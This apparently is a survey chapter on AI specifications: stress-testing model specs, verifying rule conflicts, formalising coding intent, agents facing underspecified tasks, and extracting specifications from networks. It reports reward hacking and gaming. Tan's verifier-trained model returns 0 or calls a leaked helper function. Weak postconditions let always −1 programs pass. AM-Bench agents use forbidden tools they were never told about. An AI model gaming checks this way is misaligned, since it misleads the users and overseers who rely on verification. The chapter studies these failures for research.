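Developers who write their own specifications can add priorities and worked examples to a bare list of principles. OpenAI's Model Spec assigns each rule an authority level, and when two rules conflict, the one with the higher level takes precedence. Users can override many of the defaults, for example by asking the model to insult them for fun. The Model Spec also includes worked examples, such as a good and a bad reply to someone who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. But the levels don't settle conflicts between rules at the same level, and no set of examples covers every case.

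In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for such gaps using requests that put two values in conflict. They drew random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write requests for each pair. In one request, a user about to meet the company's board wants a paragraph with no caveats, promising that a move to the cloud will definitely save 50% on IT costs.

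Zhang and colleagues put more than 300,000 such requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. They measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores, using whichever value divided the models more. They counted a standard deviation of 1.5 or more as high. For example, the standard deviation would be 1.5 if six models' answers scored 5 and the other six scored 2. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

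To find out whether disagreement between models pointed to problems in the specification, Zhang and colleagues checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. Three language models judged each answer by majority vote, and an answer could fail because its compliance was unclear. All five answers failed for 1.1% of randomly chosen requests, compared with 5.1% of requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. When requests were grouped into narrower bands of disagreement, the share rose from 0.7% in the lowest band to 9.7% in the highest.

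The reasoning behind this test is that if five models try very different answers and none complies, perhaps no answer can. For example, some requests for risky information also have a legitimate use in research. A model that refuses may violate the rule to assume good intentions, and one that answers may violate a safety rule. Different combinations of disagreement and compliance suggest different problems:

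| | The models answer differently | The models answer alike |
|---|---|---|
| All answers break the specification | The rules may conflict | The models may share a mistake, or the rules may conflict |
| All answers comply | The rules may be too loose to separate good answers from poor ones | No sign of a problem |

Zhang and colleagues found an example of loose rules when they tested a request for help building self-defence tools. All the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some also suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves and others only refused, but the judges found all the answers compliant.

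In another case, all five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, so looking only for disagreement between models would have missed it. The judges flagged it because the Model Spec also has a rule that models should present perspectives from across the range of opinion. Zhang and colleagues see a conflict between that rule and the rules about factual accuracy.

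The most worrying gaps in a specification are the ones every model fills in the same wrong way. Suppose a specification tells models to protect "the user's privacy" but its writers forgot to cover other people's. A user pastes in a friend's medical records and asks for a funny post about them. If every model writes the post, no disagreement will reveal the gap, and judges who read the rule literally will find that every answer complies. Roy and Huang's learner has a similar blind spot because it never makes the query that would expose a mistake shared by all its candidate formulas.

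Models can also disagree when the specification is clear, because they differ in ability and training. Outsiders also don't know which version of the Model Spec OpenAI used for each model. The judges are another source of error. Pairs of judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 found fault with 48% of answers, compared with 36% for o3. Zhang and colleagues read some of the cases where judges disagreed and concluded that most of the disagreements came from different interpretations of the rules, so these disagreements can also show where the text needs work.

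### Checking and revising the text

Another approach looks for conflicts in the text itself, without testing any model's behaviour. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, split the August 2026 version of the Model Spec into 405 rules. Each rule has an authority level, a condition for when it applies and a statement of what the model should then do. They grouped related rules at the same level and had Claude Opus 5 look for conflicts within each group. To report a conflict, Claude had to describe a concrete situation where two rules apply, explain why no reply could satisfy both, and show that nothing in the surrounding text resolves it.

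It reported 13 conflicts, and two human reviewers confirmed five. In one, a developer's program sends the sentence "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" for translation and will process the reply automatically. One rule requires the model to return only the translation, and another requires it to point out false premises. In another conflict, a user asks the model to add explanatory comments to code that contains a syntax error, and wants only the code back. The model should leave the rest of the code unchanged, but it should return code that runs.

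One of the five cases is less convincing. A mother describes putting her child at risk and asks the model to tell her she's not a bad mother. Xie and colleagues cite a rule that the model *may* be polite to avoid worsening worries about self-image, and another against flattery. The model can follow both rules by not using the permission, so they don't conflict under Xie and colleagues' definition.

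Requiring an argument for each conflict removed many false alarms. Without this requirement, the same model reported 221 conflicts in the same groups of rules, and the reviewers confirmed three of them. When the model received the whole Model Spec in a single prompt, it reported 16 conflicts, and the reviewers confirmed none. Nobody knows how many conflicts the Model Spec contains, so these results don't show how many the method missed. The method looks only for conflicts, so it wouldn't find a rule that someone forgot to write. Xie and colleagues reported the five cases to the Model Spec's developers, who began internal discussions.

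*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) uses disagreement between language models to revise a written definition as well as to test it. Berlin and Swanda work at Cisco on classifiers that detect harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime in conversations. Several models apply the same definition to the same conversations. When they disagree, an AI system traces the disagreement to a part of the definition and drafts a change. A person accepts, edits or rejects the change, and the models label the conversations again. The definition of harassment grew to more than 300 lines, with rulings on cases such as fictional abuse that has no real target.

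With one-paragraph definitions, pairs of models disagreed on 2 to 66 of every 1,000 real conversations. With the long definitions, the strongest models disagreed on fewer than 3, and in the best case disagreement fell by a factor of 57. Longer definitions helped only models that could follow them, and GPT-5.4 Nano still disagreed about ten times as often as the stronger models. In a separate test on non-violent crime, three human annotators with the full definition were not unanimous on 301 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 84 for three language models.

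When models agree, they are interpreting a definition in the same way, but the definition may still not match what its writers want. Berlin and Swanda recommend using models from different companies, because related models share biases and may agree even when the text is unclear. Models from different companies may still share some assumptions, so a person has to decide what each category should cover.

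OpenAI revises the Model Spec partly in response to public feedback and to cases where reasonable readers interpret a rule differently. It compares the document to a constitution that needs case law, because its writers can't anticipate every situation.

The text can also influence what a model learns from examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues train a model on artificial documents that discuss its specification and the reasons behind it, then fine-tune it on examples of good behaviour. They find that two models with identical fine-tuning can generalise differently if their documents discussed different specifications. Like preference labels, the examples fit more than one principle, and the documents influence which one the model learns.

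## Can an incomplete request be turned into a checkable specification?

People and models can read the same written principle differently. A formal specification of a program is less open to interpretation because software can check it. The hard part is turning a request in ordinary language into such a specification, a task Lahiri calls intent formalization. He argues that this task has become urgent because AI now writes code faster than people can review it.

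### One request, two meanings

Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from a list of whole numbers. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one program could keep one copy of each number and return [1, 2, 3, 4], and another could drop every number that occurs more than once and return [1, 3, 4]. Language models typically write the first program. A user who wanted the second may not notice, because the code runs and the output looks reasonable.

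Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues had used the same example in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2023). A postcondition is a condition that a function's result must satisfy. GPT-4's postcondition for the second meaning requires every number in the result to occur exactly once in the original list. This rules out [1, 2, 3, 4], since 2 occurs twice in the original, but an empty list satisfies it. Lahiri's version also requires every number that occurs exactly once in the original to appear in the result. This excludes the empty list but still accepts [1, 1, 3, 4], which contains a duplicate.

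Lahiri describes a range of artefacts that can make a request precise:

- *Tests* give an input and the expected output. One test is enough to separate the two meanings above, but it covers only one list.
- *Code contracts* are conditions that a program checks as it runs, such as the postconditions above.
- *Logical contracts* are conditions in a language such as Dafny, whose verifier tries to prove that the code meets them for every possible input.
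- *Domain-specific languages* allow specifications so complete that a tool can generate the code from them. A system called 3DGen used one to turn the prose descriptions of 20 network formats into verified programs that read them.

Tests and code contracts work in any mainstream programming language. The other two give stronger guarantees but require more elaborate specifications.

### Scoring a specification with tests

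Researchers have no definitive statement of what a user wants, so they score specifications against tests they assume are correct. A specification counts as sound if it accepts the expected output of every test. To measure completeness, researchers alter the expected outputs and count how many of the altered outputs the specification rejects. Neither measurement requires a program, so researchers can make both before anyone writes the code.

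This method exposed the gap in the "strong" specification for the common elements of two lists, which required only that every number in the result be in both lists and that none appear twice. The corrected version also requires every number that is in both lists to be in the result. Suppose a test has the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] and the expected output [2, 3]:

| Altered output | Mistake | Original specification | Corrected specification |
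|---|---|---|---|
| [2, 3, 4] | 4 is not in the first list | Rejects | Rejects |
| [2, 2, 3] | 2 appears twice | Rejects | Rejects |
| [2] | 3 is missing | Accepts | Rejects |
| [ ] | Both numbers are missing | Accepts | Rejects |

The original specification scores 50% and the corrected one 100%. With only the first two alterations, both would have scored 100%, so how well the score measures a specification depends on which alterations are used. An alteration can also produce another correct answer, which the specification should accept. For example, if order doesn't matter, [3, 2] is as correct as [2, 3]. In the full evaluation, the measurements exposed three specifications that experts had mislabelled and two that were inconsistent because of copying errors.

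Endres and colleagues measured completeness with faulty programs instead of altered outputs. They had language models attempt each task many times and kept the attempts that failed a test, because these resemble real mistakes more than random edits to correct code do. On average, postconditions that only checked the result's type caught 27% of the faulty programs, while those that required part of the result to equal another expression caught 89%.

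A model can also use these scores to improve its postconditions. *SpecMind* (Le, Pham et al., 2026) gives the example of a function that returns the largest number in a list that occurs at least as many times as its own value, or −1 if there is none. When a model just kept retrying, its postconditions began "the result is −1 or ...", so a program that always returned −1 would pass. When it could test conditions before submitting one, it eventually added that −1 is allowed only if no number qualifies. On 164 programming problems, 99.4% of the resulting postconditions were correct, and they caught 89.6% of the faulty programs. However, the method works from finished code, and the tests and faulty programs that define the scores also guide the model. The scores therefore measure how well it can describe a known program, which is easier than working out what a user wants.

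### Asking about inputs on which programs differ

TiCoder, a system that Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues describe in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), consults the user. It works as follows:

1. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every program.
3. It shows the user the test that splits the programs most evenly, and the user says whether the test is right, wrong or undefined.
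4. It discards the programs that contradict the answer, then picks another test.

A test's score is the size of the smaller group of programs divided by the size of the larger. With five programs, a three-to-two split scores 2/3, a four-to-one split scores 1/4, and a test on which all five agree scores 0. Roy and Huang's learner chose its queries about temporal rules for a similar reason. For the duplicates request, TiCoder could use a test that checks whether [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] should give [1, 3, 4]. But if every candidate program keeps one copy of each number, that test scores 0, so the score would not favor it.

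Fakhoury and colleagues tested the approach with 15 programmers, most of them from academia. Each worked on three short tasks with five programs per task, four faulty ones written by AI and a correct one from the benchmark. Participants who saw only the five programs gave the right answer 40% of the time. The rate was 84% for those who first judged two tests as right or wrong, and they also reported less mental effort. Correct judgements removed one or two of the wrong programs, which would raise the success rate of a random guess from 20% to at most 33%. The tests therefore probably also helped people understand the task or check the programs that remained.

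In a third version, participants had to supply the expected output themselves. Their success rate was 64%, not significantly better than with no tests. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. When the test gave 0 as the expected output for [1, 2, 4, 6], everyone agreed. When participants had to fill in the answer, half wrote 3. This mistake made TiCoder discard every correct program. People who accept a right answer may also accept a wrong one, so Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential that users can skip a test.

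Another TiCoder experiment used two larger sets of problems, with the reference solution simulating a user who always answers correctly. Within five questions, the share of problems whose top-ranked program was correct rose by about 46 percentage points on average.

### Postconditions that find real bugs

Comments often describe what code should do, and a language model can turn them into postconditions without asking anyone. Endres and colleagues tried this on 525 historical bugs from Defects4J, a collection of faults in Java projects. Two models wrote 33,600 postconditions for the functions involved. A postcondition counted as catching a bug if it passed every test on the repaired code and failed at least one on the faulty code. Together, the models caught 64 bugs, or about one in eight. With any single style of prompt, GPT-4 caught at most 47.

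One of these bugs was in a function that wraps text. Its comment gave the maximum number of characters per line, but some lines came out longer. Without seeing the code, GPT-4 wrote the condition that no line may exceed the maximum. Another bug could make a statistical function return a negative number, although the correct result is never negative, and the postcondition "the result is at least 0" caught it. For the same function, Daikon, which infers properties from test runs, reported that the result was always one of two particular values, which was true of the tests but not something anyone had intended.

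The experiment used the repaired code to decide which postconditions were right, but a programmer looking for an unknown bug doesn't have the repaired code. Even in the better of GPT-4's two settings, only 39% of single postconditions compiled and passed the tests on that code, so the programmer would have to sort real warnings from many false ones.

Later work has adapted the method to a smaller model and improved its ability to catch bugs. In *Breaking the Myth*, Zhang, Wang and Zhai (2025) trained a small model on about 1,500 examples. Its postconditions caught about 11% of the Defects4J bugs they tested, similar to the much larger GPT-4o. On another set of faulty programs, Le and colleagues' method caught 1.42 to 2.14 times as many bugs as the original method. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) uses models to write full contracts, which add preconditions stating which inputs a function is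 meant to accept. With these contracts, an automatic verifier found 9 to 11 more real bugs than with postconditions alone. Preconditions matter because the verifier checks every possible input, including ones the function was never meant to handle.

### Weak specifications in training

A verifier can check whether a program meets its specification, but a weak specification is easy to meet. The Dafny postcondition "true" allows any result, so every program satisfies it. A model that earns reward only when the verifier accepts its specification therefore has an incentive to write weak ones.

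Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, add a reward for rejecting wrong outputs. Their system runs an existing program on various inputs, then has a language model propose plausible wrong outputs for them. Take a function that returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. A weak specification covers only lists that aren't empty and requires the result to be at least as large as every number in the list. A stronger one adds that the result must be in the list:

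| Input | Wrong output | Weak specification | Stronger specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 14 | Accepts | Rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 100 | Accepts | Rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 3 | Rejects | Rejects |
| [ ] | 99 | Accepts | Accepts |

A specification scores 0.5 if it is readable, compiles and passes the verifier, plus up to 0.5 in proportion to the share of wrong outputs it rejects. The weak one scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 1/4 = 0.625, and the stronger one scores 0.875. Neither handles the empty list, so the model can still raise its score by writing a better specification. Specifications that allow every output, such as "true", score 0.

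After this training, a model with 7 billion parameters produced a verifiable specification for 16.8% of 232 unfamiliar programs, up from 11.2%, when given eight attempts at each. The share of wrong outputs rejected rose from 21.4% to 27.0%. Both figures are still low. In a test with a smaller model, removing the reward for passing the verifier increased the share of wrong outputs rejected, but fewer specifications passed the verifier than before training.

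Under these specifications, an output counts as wrong if the program would not have produced it, so they can preserve the program's bugs, just as rules mined from its runs can.

The opposite task is to write a program for a given specification. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a model to do this in Dafny, using the verifier's verdict as the reward. On tasks held out from training, the average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1% of the maximum, including partial credit for programs that compiled but did not pass the verifier. Tan then looked at what the model had written for five of these tasks and found two kinds of shortcut:

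- *Trivial conditions.* The postcondition for a packing problem required only that the result not be negative. The model's program returned 0 for every input.
- *Leaked answers.* The specification for a problem about the area of a farm used a helper function that computed the answer. The model's program simply called it.

Five tasks are too few to show how much of the gain came from shortcuts. But the first example depends on almost the same condition that caught the bug in the statistical function. The programmers of that function were trying to compute something useful, so a negative result revealed a mistake. Tan's model was trained only to satisfy the verifier, so the condition did not push it to solve the problem. A partial specification can therefore be a good check on code written for the right purpose but a bad training target.

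Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the tasks in a larger collection for how well each specification matched its description and whether it gave away the answer. Filtering on these ratings removed 1,185 of the 2,334 tasks. On the remaining tasks, a larger model that could revise each program up to three times after seeing the verifier's errors improved its verification rate from 5.4% to 31.1%. The filter relies on a language model, which can misread the descriptions.

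Tests can also check a specification. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote specifications for 110 Dafny programs. Tests with known answers revealed that some specifications had passed the verifier with postconditions that were too weak. Four programs had preconditions that were too weak or postconditions that were too strong. The model corrected all four after the researchers added tests that should fail and reported an error whenever the verifier accepted one.

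### Requirements hidden in the context

An agent that carries out a task over many steps can often use information beyond the request. In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a benchmark of 1,899 tasks that combine a long document, such as a manual, with a short request. In their example, a user asks for a log of anomalies in a stream of events. The document requires the log to contain the exact flag "Sequence_Gap_Warning" if an event number is skipped. An answer that identifies the missing number but omits the flag fails.

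The benchmark checks 31,592 requirements, and at least 55% concern rules like this one rather than facts. Zhong and colleagues could trace 95.5% of these rules to the material the model received. They found no basis in the material for 0.4%, and the available text was too short to judge the rest. Only 23.3% of the rules could be inferred from the request alone.

GPT-5.1 met 76% of all requirements, but it met every requirement in only 22.6% of tasks. Twelve other methods, including better ways of searching the document, each raised this by less than one percentage point. The success rate rose to 28.1% when Zhong and colleagues had the model list the rules it could find, answer, check its answer against them and repair any violations. Lists of rules from other tasks gave worse results than no list, so the gain came from the rules themselves and not from the extra effort. The model's own lists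 covered 94.4% of the rules in the benchmark, but it still failed more than 70% of tasks, so following all the rules was harder than finding them.

Asking the user about gaps like these would mostly waste their time. The agent needs to ask when the answer is in neither the request nor the context.

### Guessing or asking

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when information really is missing. It used 48 tasks, each written in seven versions. One version was complete, and the other six left the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. For example, a request to count the lines in a file became a request for "a suitable summary" in one version, and in another it named the file without saying what to produce. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses (the software that manages a model's context and tools),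 for a total of 20,160 runs.

A run was successful if the agent completed the intended task and obeyed all of its constraints, including any that the agent had not been told about. Nobody answered the agents' questions. To estimate what answers would have been worth, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked with its average result on the complete version:

| What was unclear | Completed | Obeyed constraints | Successful | Estimated success with answers |
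|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

When the instructions omitted the goal, agents left most of the work unfinished, which a user would notice. Without the constraints, agents finished as often as with complete instructions, but every finished run broke a rule. The design partly explains this, since the tasks included tools for forbidden actions and an agent that was never told the rule may have had no way of knowing it. A user who omitted the constraints would still face this problem and might not notice it, because the finished work may look exactly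 as requested.

Answers would have helped most when the goal was missing and least when the constraints were ambiguous or missing, because an agent that sees no obstacle has little reason to ask. Huang and colleagues therefore advise users to state first what an agent may do and access. How often agents asked also depended on the harness. Averaged over the incomplete versions, the same five models asked in 26.6% of runs in one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three.

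In *LHAW* (2026), Pu, Lee and colleagues let agents ask a simulated user questions. They removed details from tasks in three existing benchmarks and ran agents on the altered tasks to see whether each detail mattered. They classed a gap as critical if agents always failed and harmless if they always succeeded. This produced 285 incomplete tasks. The simulated user, a language model, knew the missing details and answered only questions about them.

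The table shows results from two of the benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests the use of software tools and SWE-Bench Pro tests code repair. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded:

| Benchmark | Model | Runs with a question | Solved without a user | Solved with a user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% |
| MCP-Atlas | GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% |
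| MCP-Atlas | Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.2 | 81% | 69% | 91% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 79% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 73% | 72% |

Opus 4.5 solved 100% of the complete versions of the MCP-Atlas tasks, so asking questions recovered more than half of what it had lost. GPT-5.2 asked the most questions but gained the least per question on MCP-Atlas, and a language-model judge found unnecessary questions in 38% of the runs in which GPT-5.2 asked any. These models date from late 2025. The newer models in AM-Bench also rarely asked questions in most harnesses, though they had no user to answer them.

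How a detail goes missing also affects whether agents ask about it. Pu and colleagues found that replacing a file's name with "the file" could be especially harmful because agents often guessed wrong with confidence, whereas deleting the detail could make the gap more obvious. In the AM-Bench estimates, which fit this finding, agents did worse with a missing goal than with an ambiguous one, but would have done better with the missing goal if their questions had been answered.

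Questions also interrupt people, and agents can ask fewer of them when the user is busy. When Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that the user was sitting with it and waiting to help, it asked 266 questions over 300 runs, and its average score for partial progress rose by 25.6 percentage points. When they told it that the user was very busy, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. However, the simulated user always had the right answer, while half of the programmers who had to tell TiCoder the smallest number missing from [1, 2, 4, 6] did not.

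## What can be recovered from the trained network itself?

A trained network contains information about its task that nobody wrote down, such as what a handwritten 1 looks like. Researchers have therefore tried to extract specifications from networks, much as the first specification miners extracted rules from running programs. Both approaches risk including mistakes in the specification, because they describe what the system does.

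### Small changes to known examples

Most work on verifying image classifiers uses one kind of specification. It takes an image with a known label and requires the network to give the same label to every image that differs from it by at most ε. The usual measure of difference is the largest change in any single pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. If ε is 0.05, every pixel may become lighter or darker by up to 0.05.

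This specification rules out adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool the network, but it covers very few of the images the network is meant to handle. Moving a handwritten 1 sideways by one pixel leaves the digit the same but can turn a black pixel white, a difference of 1. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) measured the distances between images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Even the two closest images of the same digit were well over 0.05 apart, the largest ε in a 2021 verification competition. Proving the specification at that ε around every training image would therefore cover none of the test images.

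A larger ε doesn't solve the problem. One training image of a 1 had an adversarial example at a distance of 0.2, which the network classified as an 8. This training image was the closest one to a test image that was more than 0.2 away. Any ε large enough to include the test image would also include the adversarial example, so the proof would fail.

### Activation patterns

Geng and colleagues instead describe the images of a digit by the neurons they activate. In the networks they studied, a neuron is active if its output is positive and inactive if its output is zero. An activation pattern lists some neurons that must be active and some that must be inactive, and leaves the rest free. They mine the pattern for the digit 1 in three steps:

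1. Run every training image labelled 1 through the network.
2. Count how often each neuron is active.
3. Require a neuron to be active if it was active for at least a share δ of the images, and inactive if it was active for at most 1 − δ of them.

Suppose δ is 0.99 and there are 1,000 images. A neuron that was active for 995 of them must be active, one that was active for 4 must be inactive, and one that was active for 600 can be either.

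A solver called Marabou then tries to prove that the network outputs the label 1 for every possible input that follows the pattern, not just those in a dataset. With δ at 0.99, the proof succeeded for the digit 1. The researchers also proved that no input can follow the patterns of two different digits.

The choice of δ determines how much the pattern covers. MNIST has 1,135 test images of a 1:

| δ | Images of a 1 that follow the pattern | Images of other digits that follow it |
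|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 (99%) | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 (84%) | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 (40%) | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 (11%) | 0 |

A lower δ puts more neurons in the pattern, so fewer images follow it. With δ at 1.00, the pattern is too loose for the proof, because even among images within 0.2 of a known 1, the solver could rule out only two of the nine wrong labels. The 84% reported in the paper's abstract as the share of MNIST covered is for the digit 1 alone. Across all ten digits, 78% of test images followed the pattern of their own digit.

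Patterns can also contain neurons that the proof doesn't need. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) remove neurons from a pattern one at a time, and keep each removal if the solver can still complete the proof. Their example is a collision-avoidance network for unmanned aircraft, which gives one of five instructions. For the instruction "weak left", small neighbourhoods around three known cases covered 4% of the relevant situations. A pattern mined from the whole region covered 26%, and removing unnecessary neurons raised this to 32%. For a large image classifier, the researchers could estimate which neurons mattered, but a formal proof was still impractical.

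### What a pattern cannot show

The proof shows that whenever certain neurons are in a certain state, the same network outputs "1". Suppose someone had swapped the labels 1 and 7 throughout the training data. The network would learn to call a 1 a "7", and most images of a 1 would match the pattern mined for "7". The solver could then validly prove that the network labels every input with this pattern as a "7", even though the network would be wrong about nearly every 1 and 7.

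MNIST contains a milder version of this problem. With δ at 0.99, 24 test images followed the pattern of a digit that didn't match their label. Geng and colleagues found that such images often look ambiguous to people too, and they suspect the labels are wrong. They may be right, but a person would have to look at the images to check.

Adding a pattern to a specification also changes which inputs it covers. The 2021 competition included seven MNIST images with known adversarial examples nearby. When the researchers considered only inputs that also followed the pattern for the right digit, the solver proved all seven safe within 0.05 and six of them within 0.3. The network still misread the adversarial examples, but the specification no longer covered them because they didn't follow the pattern. This is useful if the system checks the pattern while it runs and treats any input that breaks it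 as suspicious. For the digit 1, such a check would also flag 16% of genuine images.

### Rules from data and from older algorithms

A specification can expose a network's mistakes only if it draws on something other than the network. Jin and colleagues use labelled data, from which their method builds boxes of inputs with a decision tree that repeatedly splits the data wherever this best separates the labels. They compared the resulting rules with rules written by experts for predicting the speed of a mobile data connection. The experts' rules applied to 41% of test cases and were correct in about 90% of those, while the automatic rules applied to nearly all cases and were correct in about 72%.

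They then checked a small neural network against the automatic rules. In one violation, the connection had been getting steadily faster, but the network predicted a sharp drop. A verifier can prove that a network obeys a rule for every input in the rule's box, but the rule's accuracy depends on the data behind it. The automatic rules were wrong in 28% of the cases they covered, so a violation is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the network is at fault. On a harder task with 4,096 inputs, the rules were wrong in 57% of test cases. Every rule still met its PAC guarantee, because the guarantee counts cases outside a rule's box as correct.

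Neural networks in computer systems often replace algorithms that engineers have relied on for years. Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems*, use records of how these older algorithms behave. Their tool, SpecTRA, works as follows:

1. It divides the possible inputs into cells, and keeps those where it has plenty of observations of every older algorithm.
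2. For each cell, it lists every output that any of the algorithms gave. If the list includes all possible outputs, it discards the cell, because the cell says nothing about what to avoid.
3. It merges nearby cells with similar outputs into a rule.

In video streaming, for example, an algorithm chooses one of six levels of picture quality for the next four-second piece of video. One of SpecTRA's rules permits only the two lowest levels when the player has only 4 to 5 seconds of video in reserve and each of the last three pieces took roughly 3 to 9 seconds to download. This makes sense because a larger download could freeze the video.

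Here engineers have to trust the older algorithms. A neural network that found a better choice than theirs would break the rules, so Chaudhary and colleagues treat the rules as guidance rather than strict requirements. The rules also describe the older algorithms imperfectly. In congestion control, which decides how fast to send data over a network, the two older algorithms obeyed the applicable rules in 81% and 79% of test cases, while the neural networks obeyed them in practically all cases. Obeying the rules is therefore not the same as behaving like the algorithms that engineers trust.

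### A second network as the specification

Limits on individual inputs can't express a requirement such as "brake for stop signs", because no simple set of limits on pixels picks out the images with a stop sign. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) uses a second network, called a specification network, to recognise the sign. The requirement becomes "if the specification network detects a stop sign, the driving network must slow the car down". The tool translates both networks into equations and searches for an image that violates the requirement. If none exists, the requirement holds for every possible image.

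This proves only that the driving network brakes whenever the specification network detects a stop sign, not that the specification network detects every stop sign. The requirement still holds if both networks miss a sign half covered in snow, and it would hold even if the specification network never detected anything. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training the two networks on different data, and preferably giving them different designs, so that they are less likely to share mistakes. They also suggest that regulators could supply specification networks.

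Their experiments used much simpler tasks than driving. They trained classifiers for traffic signs and MNIST digits, with three hidden layers of 10 or 12 neurons. Whenever a specification network recognised a particular sign or digit, the classifier was required to recognise it too. The tool proved this for all the traffic-sign classifiers, which the researchers attributed to the low resolution of the images (16 by 16 pixels). For the digits, it found violations in every case but one, where it ran out of time.

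An image that violates a requirement may look like random noise, which a real camera would never record. To exclude such images, Xie and colleagues can add a third network that classifies whether an image resembles the training data. The proof then also depends on that network's output.

### Inferring a language model's reward

Language models are far larger than the networks in these proofs, and their tasks have no short list of correct labels. Researchers have instead tried to infer a model's reward from how training changed its answers. Training usually balances the reward against staying close to the original model. If it fully succeeds, the probability of answer y to prompt x becomes

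P_after(y | x) = P_before(y | x) × e^(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose β is 1 and training changes the probabilities of two answers to the same prompt from 10% each to 20% and 5%. Z(x) is the same for both, so the first answer's reward must be higher by ln(20/5), or about 1.4. Z(x) differs between prompts, so we can't compare the rewards of answers to different prompts this way. This ambiguity is harmless because the model only chooses between answers to the same prompt.

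The formula attributes every change to the reward. If training happened to make a model use more exclamation marks, the inferred reward would favour exclamation marks, even if nobody had rewarded them.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, tested this approach on Llama-2-7B using five reward models. For each prompt, they show a new network one answer from the trained model and four from the original, and train it to score the trained model's answer highest. The network's score is the inferred reward. It agreed with the known reward about which of two answers was better 84% to 88% of the time, and its rank correlation with the known reward was 0.81 to 0.89.

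They also retrained the original model on the inferred reward. GPT-4 preferred the new model's answers to those of the model they were trying to reproduce 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no overall preference. A standard method that learns directly from the answers, without inferring a reward, did slightly better. Copying a model's behaviour therefore doesn't require a separate reward, but having one gives people something to inspect.

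The researchers could calculate these scores only because they knew the true training reward. The same is true of the other two methods below. Outsiders usually don't know the reward behind a commercial model, so they can't check an inferred one this way.

Even a known reward is an imperfect standard for judging these methods. A model may have learned a different goal that earned the same reward in training, like the agents that ran to the end of the level instead of looking for the coin. A method that correctly identified this goal would score poorly against the known reward. The known reward is also only a stated specification, which may differ from the intended one. If the reward comes from a toxicity classifier that mistakes slang for abuse, a perfect reconstruction will include the mistake.

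### When many rewards fit

*The Alignment Auditor* keeps a probability distribution over rewards and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers a model uses to represent a text. Its evidence is pairs of outputs, one from the original model and one from a version trained to avoid toxic language. A reward becomes more probable if it scores the trained version's output higher. The method works through the pairs in five rounds, starting each round from the previous round's distribution.

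The researchers tested models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, using a toxicity classifier as the known reward. For Llama-3.2-1B, they compared the five-round method with a single round of inference. Their logarithmic measure of the distribution's volume fell from −196 to −897, but the inferred reward became no better at picking the trained model's output (76.0% with one round and 75.2% with five), though it became somewhat better at separating toxic from harmless texts.

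Llama-3.2-1B represents each piece of text with 2,048 numbers. If each number has its own weight, the large drop in volume means that the typical uncertainty about a weight fell by only about 16%.

The extra rounds did help when the researchers trained the original model on the inferred reward. With the reward from the first round, the model avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluent text, and toxicity fell about as much as with the known reward. The distribution could also help identify where the inferred reward was unreliable. When the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords, the scores from the plausible rewards varied more for the affected outputs, which made most of those outputs easy to detect. The toxicity classifier's score detected them barely better than chance.

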